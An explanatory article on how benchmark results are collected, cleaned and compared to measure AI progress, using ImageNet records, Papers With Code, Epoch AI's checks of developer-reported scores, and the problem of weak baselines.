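# Measuring AI progress from compiled benchmark results

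## What a tally of published results records and what it is used for

Researchers who build AI systems compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The paper that introduces a system usually reports its scores on several benchmarks. A tally lists results on one benchmark from many papers or developers' reports, with a date and source for each. Forecasters and AI researchers use tallies to measure how fast the field improves and to work out where the improvement comes from.

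Most benchmarks are of little use for measuring progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and about half had results from fewer than three dates. By contrast, image classification on ImageNet has hundreds of results since 2010 and is still in use. *ViT-5* (2026), which introduces a new image-recognition network, calls it the most widely used benchmark for networks of that kind.

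### The ImageNet test and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became a benchmark through a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the competition, reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a system during development) and 100,000 for the final test. From 2011 on, the organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams submitted their systems' predictions to a server for scoring.

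Each image has exactly one official label, even where the photograph shows several things. An image with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system has no way to tell which of the two the annotators had in mind. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. If *C<sub>i</sub>* is the label of image *i* and *c<sub>i1</sub>*, …, *c<sub>i5</sub>* are the guesses, the top-5 error over *N* images is

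error = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> *d*(*c<sub>ij</sub>*, *C<sub>i</sub>*),

where *d* is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. In words, it is the share of images for which all five guesses miss. Top-1 error counts only the guess in which the system has most confidence, and accuracy is one minus error. The competition ranked teams by top-5 error. Later papers mostly give top-1 accuracy on the validation images, whose labels are public.

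The 2012 winner had a top-5 error of 16.4%, which means it missed on about 16,400 of the 100,000 test images. With a test set this large, the random choice of images has little effect on the error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test set many times and got a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.04% to 16.80%.

The labels are a bigger worry. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that roughly 20% of the validation labels are wrong and that 15–21% of the validation images contain objects from more than one category. A top-1 accuracy of 90% therefore means that the model's top prediction matched the official label for 90% of the images, and a perfect recogniser would probably score below 100%.

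### What one row holds

Each row of a tally lists a method, its date, its score and the paper that reported it. A good row also lists the amount of training data and the training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train the model. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

The table below compares two real rows. AlexNet, a University of Toronto network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and turned the field towards deep neural networks. Its figures come from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which compiled a tally of 124 ImageNet models. CoCa is a later and much larger model, and its row comes from OpenCodePapers' public results table, *image classification on imagenet*.

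| | AlexNet | CoCa |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2012 | 4 May 2022 |
| Top-1 accuracy | about 63% | 91.0% |
| Source | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | the CoCa paper |
| Training compute | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | no figure |
| Training images | 1.28 million | no figure |

The gaps in the CoCa column are typical. Most papers do not report how much compute they used, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it for the models in their tally.

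The state of the art on a given date is the best score reported so far. Plotting it over time gives the record curve, which changes only when a result beats all earlier ones. In March 2020, a method called Meta Pseudo Labels reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy. SwinV2-G reached 90.17% in November 2021, so its result was added to the tally but did not change the curve.

### Three questions

People use a tally to find out how good the best systems are, how fast the best score rises, and how much of the rise comes from better methods and how much from more compute. Each of these questions is harder to answer than the one before.

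Reading the top of a list of published results is almost enough to see how well the best systems perform. A review by Byerly et al. examined the 40 highest ImageNet accuracies on the website Papers With Code, which came from 22 papers, to see which techniques the leading models used. But the answer depends on which models are included. CoCa's 91.0% was still first on the OpenCodePapers table in January 2026, but that table mixes models trained on large outside collections with models trained only on the competition's own images. *ViT-5* uses only those images and reports 86.0%, which it presents as the state of the art for networks of comparable size and compute. The table lists a 2022 network, MOAT-3, at 86.7% under the same data restriction, but both claims can be right because they cover different sets of models.

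Measuring the speed of the rise requires dates as well as scores. The competition's winners form a short record curve on their own. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover teams that used only the provided training data. The last two are from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
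| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, so the record passed human level in 2015. By 2017 the organisers had retired the classification contest. The rate of progress depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the remaining errors. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by only 1.3 from 2015 to 2017, but the earlier drop removed about a twelfth of the remaining errors and the later one more than a third.

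None of this shows why the error fell. The 2015 winners had better network designs than the 2010 winners, but they also had faster chips and used far more compute. Algorithmic progress is the part of the improvement that comes from better designs and training techniques, which let a model reach the same score with less compute or data.

The competition's history includes a small, clear example of how to separate the causes of a gain, though it concerns training data and a related task, finding and outlining every object in a picture. A University of Amsterdam team scored 22.6% on that task in 2013 (higher is better here). The organisers then enlarged the training set. The team's 2013 system scored 26.3% when trained on the larger set with no other change, and its improved 2014 system scored 32.0% on the same data. So a little under four points of the gain came from data and a little under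 six from the method. We can split the gain this way only because somebody trained the old system again on the larger set.

Published ImageNet results usually don't include an intermediate result that would separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, so researchers have to infer the split from many results at once. Erdil and Besiroglu did this with a statistical model. They attribute about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 (a 2015 design) to better methods and 35% to more compute. For the longer step from AlexNet to ViT-e, one of the largest models in their comparison, they attribute about 42% to better methods, 44% to more compute, and the rest to more data.

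### Why forecasters want the split

How long progress on a benchmark is likely to continue depends partly on whether it came from more compute or better methods. More compute takes money, chips and electricity, all of which analysts can track. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Budgets cannot keep growing like that for long, so if nearly all the progress came from compute, a forecaster should expect it to slow when spending levels off. If much of it came from methods, it could continue on flat budgets, at least for as long as researchers keep finding improvements.

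Gains from more compute and better methods also multiply. A lab with ten times the compute and methods that need half as much compute for the same result can do about as well as a lab with twenty times the compute and the old methods. A forecast based only on hardware and spending will be too low, and one that extends the record curve without accounting for what drove it assumes that compute and methods will keep improving at their old rates.

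Hernandez and Brown also had policymakers in mind. They mention a proposal that governments fund more computing at universities, so that academics can keep doing research that is becoming expensive. How much this funding matters depends partly on how much progress comes from better methods rather than more computing, because better methods lower the cost of reaching any fixed capability. That split also matters to anyone who relies on high training costs to limit a capability to a few developers.

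### Compiling results or rerunning the methods

The obvious way to get the split is to retrain the old and new methods under the same conditions and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this with open-source versions of well-known ImageNet networks. They trained nearly all of them with the same basic settings and recorded how much compute each needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their retrained AlexNet reached. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

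Rerunning gives control, but few people can do it for a whole field, partly because of the cost. AlexNet has about 61 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while one model in the OpenCodePapers table has 6.5 billion, and a fair rerun would have to train dozens of such models from scratch. Some entries have no public code; OmniVec2, at 89.3%, has no code link in that table. Others depend on private data, such as JFT, Google's internal image collection, which several of the highest entries used. Some models are closed. Kisel and colleagues could test OpenAI's GPT-4o on ImageNet images by sending it requests, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain it or count the operations used to train it.

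Erdil and Besiroglu also object that some methods work well only at the scale for which they were built, which would be a problem even if reruns were free. They cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who tried a miniature Vision Transformer (a modern design) with no more compute than a 1989 network had used and found that it did poorly. Such a method would look like no advance if it were rerun only at one modest scale. Published results, by contrast, show each method at a size its developers chose and with their tuning.

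A rerun also doesn't reproduce the past exactly. Erdil and Besiroglu left re-implementations out of their tally because they found the reported performance unreliable, and because old designs can benefit from newer software without anyone noticing. The experimenters' own choices matter too. Hernandez and Brown report that smoothing the schedule by which the training steps shrink raised the measured efficiency of many models two- to fourfold, though it made little difference to final accuracy.

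Unlike someone who reruns a method, the compiler of a tally has no control over how each score was produced and has to trust the papers. Even for a model as well known as AlexNet, the listed scores differ. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a community table built from an archive of older results, lists AlexNet at 84.6% top-5 accuracy and marks it as using extra training data, but gives no paper or date. The winning competition entry that used no extra data scored 83.6%, and Hernandez and Brown got 79.1% from a single network. Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet a top-1 accuracy of about 63%, while *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes 20 standard vision models, lists 56.52% for the version in a common software library.

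These figures describe different systems that share the name AlexNet. The figures of 84.6% and 63% match an average over seven networks, some of which were trained on additional images, and the lower ones are for a single network. The AlexNet row in the first table above may combine the two, since 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train one network, but the score beside it is for all seven.

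The test procedure can change a score as much as the model does. When Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full list of 1,000 category names and told it to choose one, it was right on 75.4% of their images. When they let it answer freely and matched its answer to the nearest category, it was right on 70.9%. *StableTTA* (2026) reports that changing the test procedure, with no new training, raised AlexNet's top-1 accuracy from 56.5% to 89.3% and brought several newer networks to about 96%, five points above the record on the OpenCodePapers table. Whoever keeps a tally has to decide whether such a result comes from the same test as CoCa's 91.0%, and that decision will change the record curve considerably.

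The compiler usually starts by collecting the published results, then checks which are comparable and draws the record curve from those. The next step is to estimate training compute for the papers that didn't report it. The compiler can then find the methods that score best for their compute and compare them across years to see how much less compute a fixed score needs. Some researchers then fit a single statistical model to the whole tally.

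## Collecting the published results

A compiler first chooses which sources to use and which results to include, then decides what to record about each result, copies the numbers, and deals with whatever the papers left out. Most compilers start from somebody else's collection rather than reading the whole literature, so they inherit its gaps and mistakes.

### Ready-made collections

An early attempt at a general collection dates from 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start addressing in its legal and policy work, but it could find no single list of the state of the art. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted the field into problems (such as recognising what a picture shows), metrics (usually a score on a particular test set) and measurements (one system's score at one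 time). They typed in some results by hand and used scripts to import others from smaller collections, such as Rodrigo Benenson's lists of computer-vision scores. The imports were incomplete, and the project's notebook still displays a log of more than thirty object-detection scores that a script skipped. Work on the project stopped after 2017.

Papers With Code, which launched in 2018, became the largest collection of benchmark results. Software extracted some of its data from tables in papers on arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their work, and volunteers entered the rest. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes a cleaner database made from the collection, with 26,495 results from 7,649 papers, up to August 2021.

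Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page by CodeSOTA, a competing service. A forum user, cqsyf, wrote in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub* that there was no announcement and that people found out when their bookmarks started opening a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the information that nobody can now fully recover.

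A frozen copy of much of the data is still on GitHub, and researchers use it, but it needs careful handling. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) needed official descriptions of 1,918 language-processing leaderboards and found none for 278 of them on the old site or in the archive. The paper listed beside a result was also sometimes a later one that had only used the method, so taking the date from that row would make the method look newer than it is.

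The replacements differ in which results they include. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it would continue the work on its own platform, but that platform only takes results for models publicly available there, which excludes closed models such as GPT-4o. In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, launched a revival of the old site. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at the launch Rogge was checking the results himself. A week later the site had about 3,000 evaluations, according to Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). The site also accepts sources outside arXiv, such as blog posts and code repositories, which matters because some developers now announce models without posting a paper there. Rogge began with prominent papers already known to hold records. That is a sensible way to show today's best scores, but a study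 of efficiency also needs the cheaper models that scored a little lower.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu did their ImageNet study, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. Each row gives a model's training compute, parameter count and amount of training data where Epoch AI can find or estimate them. A model counts as notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop or was historically important. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Major models usually appear within two weeks of release. Someone who has collected benchmark scores can look up missing compute figures there, at least for well-known models.

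Epoch AI publishes benchmark scores in a separate benchmarking hub. It gets some scores by running benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and takes others from official leaderboards or primary sources. The two sets are in separate tables, and each outside score links to its source. Running the tests in-house avoids relying on self-reported results, which developers measure and publish for their own systems. But Epoch AI can only test models it has access to, so Google's PaLM, for instance, is missing from its own runs.

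### How much of the literature a collection holds

Ott and colleagues tested how complete Papers With Code was. They picked 20 of its datasets at random, ten for language and ten for vision, and used Google Scholar to find the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They then read a random sample of 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen, or 3.84%, reported a result that was a record when it came out. If the same share holds for all 7,595 papers, about 291 contain records. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate.

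The coverage estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 papers. Ott and colleagues chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which is narrow enough to estimate how common a practice is if half of all papers follow it, but not if only 4% do. A standard 95% interval for 14 cases in 365 runs from about 2.1% to 6.4%, so coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

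It is also unclear whether the 14 papers are all the record papers in the sample or only those missing from Papers With Code. According to the description of the method, the readers looked for records that the site did not yet have, but the calculation counts the 14 as all the record papers. If they were only the missing ones, the 95 papers on the site have to be added to the 291, and coverage falls to about a quarter.

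| | Most record papers | Central estimate | Fewest record papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers counted | 6.4% | 3.84% | 2.1% |
| Number out of 7,595 | about 485 | 291 | about 160 |
| Coverage if the 14 were all the record papers | 20% | 33% | 59% |
| Coverage if the 14 were only the missing ones | 16% | 25% | 37% |

On either reading, the site probably lacked a large share of the records. The missing share may be even larger, because Ott and colleagues drew their 20 datasets from the site's own list, which left out any benchmark missing from the site.

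They consider a third enough for studying patterns across thousands of benchmarks, and they cite an earlier analysis that found the missing papers mostly had few citations. Neither point helps much with a single benchmark. If a record from an obscure paper is missing, the record curve stays flat for too long and then jumps. However, the third is an average over 20 datasets, so coverage of any one of them could be quite different, and coverage of a dataset as popular as ImageNet may have been far better.

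Missing papers may partly explain why about half of the site's benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, though Ott and colleagues think many benchmarks really did fail to catch on.

A compiler working on one benchmark can run the same test on a smaller scale by randomly sampling the papers that cite the benchmark and counting how many of their results are missing from the tally. It helps to write down beforehand whether the count will include results the tally already has.

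### Deciding which results to admit

It is best to fix inclusion rules before looking at the curve, since it is easy to find a reason to drop an awkward point afterwards. For their ImageNet tally, Erdil and Besiroglu took at most the top three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of earlier models and models that came from neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs and keeps the best.

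The limit of three stops a few papers from dominating the results. Papers often present one design in many sizes, and these are not independent evidence about progress. If one paper contributed ten rows and another contributed one, a statistical model would give the first paper's choices ten times the weight. The top three are usually the largest versions, so the limit also removes smaller versions that may have been the best available for their compute. A tally meant to find the frontier (the methods that no other method outscores without using more compute) should probably keep them.

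Leaving out re-implementations guards against scores that understate older methods. New papers usually include a table comparing their method with older ones, and the older methods often score lower there than they should. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common this is in machine learning on graphs, such as molecules and citation networks. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% gave at least one method a score significantly below what another paper had already published for it. Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly below an already published score. Treating these scores as evidence of what the older methods could do would overstate progress since then.

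But the rule also excludes good reruns. On Peptides-struct, a molecular benchmark, a simple older network held the record once later researchers had tuned it properly. The paper that introduced the benchmark had reported a much lower score for the same network. The network's inventors did neither run, so a strict ban would remove the right number along with the wrong one. Retraining an old design with better techniques can also be an advance in methods, and a tally without re-implementations omits it unless someone gives the result a new name.

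Erdil and Besiroglu excluded architecture search because they expected models found that way to improve differently with scale than other models. The search can also use a lot of compute that isn't counted in the final model's training compute. Applied strictly, however, the rule would exclude EfficientNet, a 2019 family of networks that grew out of such a search and is one of the clearest cases of algorithmic progress on ImageNet. Its smallest version was the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's reruns.

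Practical limits can exclude results even when nobody thinks of them as inclusion rules. Ritzert's collection covers only conference papers with source files on arXiv, because software reads those files more easily than PDFs. About 80% of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2022 to 2024 are on arXiv, so the collection misses roughly one in five, along with anything companies released outside conferences. Ritzert also deliberately left out tests with custom conditions, only a few training examples, or inputs designed to fool the model, because those scores don't belong in the same ranking.

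### What to record

Most collections define a result by its task, dataset, metric and value. The paper on EfficientNet, for example, yields the record "image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844" for the largest network, and another for its top-5 accuracy of 0.971. These records are enough to rank methods, but measuring progress also requires the method's exact name and version, the training data, the part of the dataset used for testing, and whether the score comes from one network or an average over several. Leaving out such a detail can cause confusion, as AlexNet's conflicting scores show.

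A useful record of a score includes the date the method first appeared, the date someone published the score, and the score's exact place in the paper. Papers With Code linked its hand-labelled results to the table cells they came from, which lets anyone check a number quickly.

Another choice is whether to keep every score or only the best ones from each paper. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) went back to 43 papers from which earlier annotators had taken 295 best results. They recorded everything in the papers' results tables and got 3,568 results. Of these, 1,919 were for baselines (existing methods included for comparison), 809 were for the papers' proposed methods and 840 were for variations on those.

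The 295 would be enough for a record curve. Comparing scores with compute also requires the variations, because a smaller version with a slightly lower score may be more efficient. The safest course is to record all of each paper's own models, label the baselines as baselines, and apply rules such as the limit of three later as a filter. A filter is quick to change, but adding rows that were left out means reading the papers again.

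Names need their own rules, because the same metric or method can appear under several names. Contributors to Papers With Code had used more than 800 different strings for metrics, and Blagec and colleagues found over 60 spellings of a single metric. Two experts spent several months cleaning up the collection. Method names are harder to match, because a small difference in name may or may not mean a different method. Ritzert's software treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one network, and Ritzert points out that it isn't obvious whether a version with extra connections between layers should count as the same network.

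### Copying the numbers

For a single benchmark with a hundred or so rows, a careful person can copy the scores by hand. Collections that cover thousands of papers need software. Papers With Code used a program called AxCell, which Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, built to work as follows:

1. It takes a paper's LaTeX source, the file from which the authors produced the PDF, and pulls out the tables. About 90% of the papers had such a file.
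2. It sorts the tables into main results, ablations (tests of a method with parts changed or removed) and irrelevant ones.
3. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or something else. To do this it looks up where the rest of the paper mentions the same words.
4. For each number, it collects clues from the row, the column, the caption and the text, and works out which leaderboard the number most likely belongs to.
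5. It discards other people's models and doubtful matches, and keeps the best remaining result for each leaderboard.

The fourth step uses a simple probability rule. If *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>M</sub>* are the clues and *k* is a leaderboard, then

P(*k* | *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>M</sub>*) ∝ P(*k*) × Π<sub>j</sub> P(*e<sub>j</sub>* | *k*),

which treats the clues as independent of each other. A clue that fits many leaderboards, such as the word "accuracy", counts for less than one that fits only a few.

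AxCell performed much better than earlier programs but still made too many mistakes to run unsupervised. In a test against human-labelled results, 37.4% of the complete records it produced were correct (precision), and it found 23.2% of the records it should have found (recall). The site therefore used it to assist volunteers. When a volunteer selected a number in a table, AxCell suggested five leaderboards. In a test with correctly labelled tables and hand-made lists of dataset and metric names, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of speech-recognition results and 97% of image-segmentation results.

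Language models later took over this work. Some of their early errors were hard to notice because the number they gave did appear in the paper. *Efficient Performance Tracking* (2024) examined 58 wrong results from the five papers on which GPT-4 did worst. In 19 cases the model confused values from different tables, for example by reporting a score on the development set (data used for tuning) as the test score. Another 18 involved material from the appendix, and in the remaining 21 the model missed the result.

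Language models can now copy numbers from papers accurately, but they still have trouble selecting and labelling the results. In tests by Timmer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99% of the numbers when given a list of the possible tasks and datasets. Only 47% of its complete records were right, because each number also needed the correct task, training set, test set, metric and type of experiment. Without the list, the share of correct records fell to 24%. Ritzert compared six newer models on ten papers. Excluding one dataset with unit problems, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons between their numbers differed by more than rounding, but the models disagreed about which rows to take and what to call the methods.

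Ritzert's full system had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 63.9% on ten papers that Ritzert had annotated by hand. At those rates, it would find about 64 of every 100 results that belong in the collection and add less than one wrong entry. Ritzert deliberately favored precision over recall, so the software rejects uncertain results. Most of the missed results were ones it wrongly classified as not comparable with the others.

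For a record curve, which plots the best score to date, accepting some missing results is reasonable only if somebody looks for missing records, because the chart can reveal a wrong entry but not a missing one. A compiler can use software to collect all the results, then check by hand each row that sets a record and search separately for records the software may have missed.

### Mistakes that survive the copying

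Some errors affect a whole column. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which Papers With Code treated a higher number as better on one benchmark and worse on another. It recorded another 662 metrics consistently. The mistake is serious because a program that draws the curve needs the correct direction to identify the best results. The winning error in the ImageNet competition kept falling after 2010, so if the table treats higher as better, the 2010 entry remains the record and the curve shows no progress.

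Careful researchers make the same mistake with single numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's performance as "36.7 top-1 accuracy" in one place, but an appendix to the same paper gives about 0.63. The two numbers add up to roughly 100%, so 36.7 is almost certainly the error rate. Anyone who copied it into a tally as an accuracy would place AlexNet more than 26 points too low and make later results look like a much bigger advance.

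A score that is too high usually distorts a record curve more than one that is too low. If someone had typed 91.0% instead of 81.0% for a model from 2019, no later entry in the OpenCodePapers table would have beaten it, and the curve would have been flat from 2019 on. A score that is too low usually falls below the curve and doesn't change it, though it will still distort a statistical model that uses every row.

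Simple checks catch many of these errors. Top-5 accuracy can't be lower than top-1 accuracy for the same predictions. An accuracy and an error rate for the same test must add up to 100%. It's also worth checking the original table when one paper's value for a model is far from those in other papers, or when a record beats the previous one by an unusual margin. Such a jump may be real, as AlexNet's was.

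### What the papers leave out

The last step is to deal with the empty cells. A compiler can usually get a missing date from the first public version of the paper. Training compute is harder to fill in. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design, the size of the dataset and the number of passes over the data. A compiler can save time by copying those details while the paper is open, along with the type and number of chips and the length of the training run.

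Estimates should go in a column of their own, with a note on how the compiler made them and how far off they could be. Epoch AI uses three labels to show the possible error. It considers a "confident" figure accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. If the compiler can't make even a speculative estimate, the cell should stay empty, because a zero or a typical value would look like data to anyone who used the tally later.

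## Checking that the results can be compared

The scores in a tally come from many papers and often aren't results of the same test, though listing them in one column makes them look that way. One model may score higher than another because it is better, but also because it took an easier version of the test, had several tries at each question, or had a tool that the other lacked. Whoever compiles the tally has to check for these differences in testing before drawing a curve.

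A table with 100 rows contains 4,950 pairs of rows, so nobody checks them all. It is enough to compare each row's test conditions with one reference set, then look more closely at the rows that set records.

### Six things to compare

| Should be the same | Example of a mismatch | How it shows in the tally |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and version | One score is from before a correction to the test, the other from after it | Many models jump on one date, or one model has two scores |
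| Metric | A top-5 score in a top-1 column | An old model sits among much newer ones |
| Extra training data | Millions of outside images, or leaked test questions | Scores from the same year fall into separate bands |
| Number of attempts | One answer against the best of several | One score for a model is far above its others |
| Prompt and tools | A bare question against an agent that can run code | A model's scores differ widely, or fall below chance |
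| Tester | The developer against an outside laboratory | One source's scores are regularly higher for the same models |

A wrong metric is the easiest mismatch to spot. If someone entered AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 84.6% in a column of top-1 scores, the 2012 network would rank just above the largest EfficientNet from 2019, which scored 84.4%, and a plot of the best score over time would show no progress between 2012 and 2019.

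A percentage score can sometimes be checked against the number of questions in the test. GPQA Diamond, a common test for language models, has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's score for GPT-5 as 85.7%. But 169 right answers would give 85.4% and 170 would give 85.9%, so 85.7% can't come from a single run through all 198 questions. It is probably an average over several runs, though such a score can also mean that the tester left some questions out.

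Differences in training data are easy to handle when papers state them. CoCa's 91.0% on ImageNet can go on a curve for models trained with outside data, and ViT-5's 86.0% on a curve for models trained without it. Leaked test questions are harder to handle, because even the developers may not know that their training data contained them. Epoch AI urges particular caution with MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, since many models have had extra training on material that may overlap with it. A leak may not show in the compiled results unless a model does suspiciously better on an old test than on a new one of the same kind.

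Extra attempts can greatly raise a score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If the problem counts as solved when any of *k* independent attempts succeeds, the model's chance of getting the point is 1 − (1 − 0.3)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 76% for four attempts. Developers can also submit the model's most common answer from many attempts, which tends to raise the score too.

If a paper leaves out one of these conditions, the compiler should mark it as unknown rather than assume the reference value. The row can stay in the tally, but its result shouldn't count as a record unless another source supports it.

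### What changes a language model's score

Testers have few choices to make with an ImageNet network, which takes a picture and returns a label, but many more with a language model. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, researchers at Epoch AI go through the steps from the prompt to the final grade and show how testers differ in carrying them out.

The researchers begin with GPQA Diamond because it is simple, but four popular programs for running it word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are) range from 0 to 1. When the researchers varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. They saw about as much variation without changing anything. On 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about three points (√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03), so a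 six-point range is unremarkable.

The required answer format can matter more than the wording, at least for weaker models. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model repeatedly gave answers in the wrong form, which the grading program gives no points. The 15% is therefore a poor measure of how much science the model knew.

The differences grow when the model works as an agent. It then needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out the most that AI can do. A tally needs to keep the two kinds of score separate,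 or an improvement in the scaffold will look like an improvement in the model.

Testers don't always run the whole test, either. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Leaving out 23 problems can change a score by only a few points. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the rest.

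The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI's researchers ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and the researchers counted a question as failed if retries didn't help. One host ignored the setting for how long the model reasons, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. Hosts made more errors with a newer model than with established ones. This matters for a record curve because a new model's first independent scores come out when such bugs are most common, and later runs may score higher.

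### Developers' scores and independent ones

Many compiled results are reported by the models' own developers, who have an interest in high scores. Epoch AI checked how reliable such scores are on GPQA Diamond. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, it compared the published score with the score Epoch AI measured. Mistral had given no score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

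| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
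| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own measurement. A result beyond about ±1.96 would be statistically significant. The eight results ranged from −1 for Mistral Large to +1 for Llama 4 Maverick, so none came close. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

However, the test could only have detected large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a developer could have published a score three points above Epoch AI's for any of these models without the difference being statistically significant. These standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty in the comparison, because most of it comes from having only 198 questions, and both sides used the same ones. Six of the seven truly self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher.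 That could be chance, or developers may be slightly better at running their own models.

The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. An older Anthropic model that isn't in the table, the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a published score of 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify them, because testers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

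Gaps can be much wider on tests that involve tools. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, gives two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, over 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI. On its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's set had 290. The two scores may therefore differ on several lines of the checklist, and both could be correct. It would be a mistake to put OpenAI's score for one model and Epoch AI's score for the next on the same curve.

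### Weak baselines

Ritzert found that papers on graph networks often understate the scores of older methods. Such weak baselines can make a field appear to progress when it doesn't. Suppose a well-tuned old system scores 25. Researchers run it carelessly, get 20, and present a new method that scores 24 as a 20% improvement. If later papers also use 20 as the baseline, they can report gains for years without any new method reaching 25.

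Something like this happened in text retrieval, the task of finding documents that match a query. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered scores on several shared document collections from papers at two conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements. A second paper from the group, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), reports that despite many claims of significant gains, absolute effectiveness did not improve over the decade. Each experiment compared a method with its own baseline, so the lack of overall progress went unnoticed until the scores were compiled in one table.

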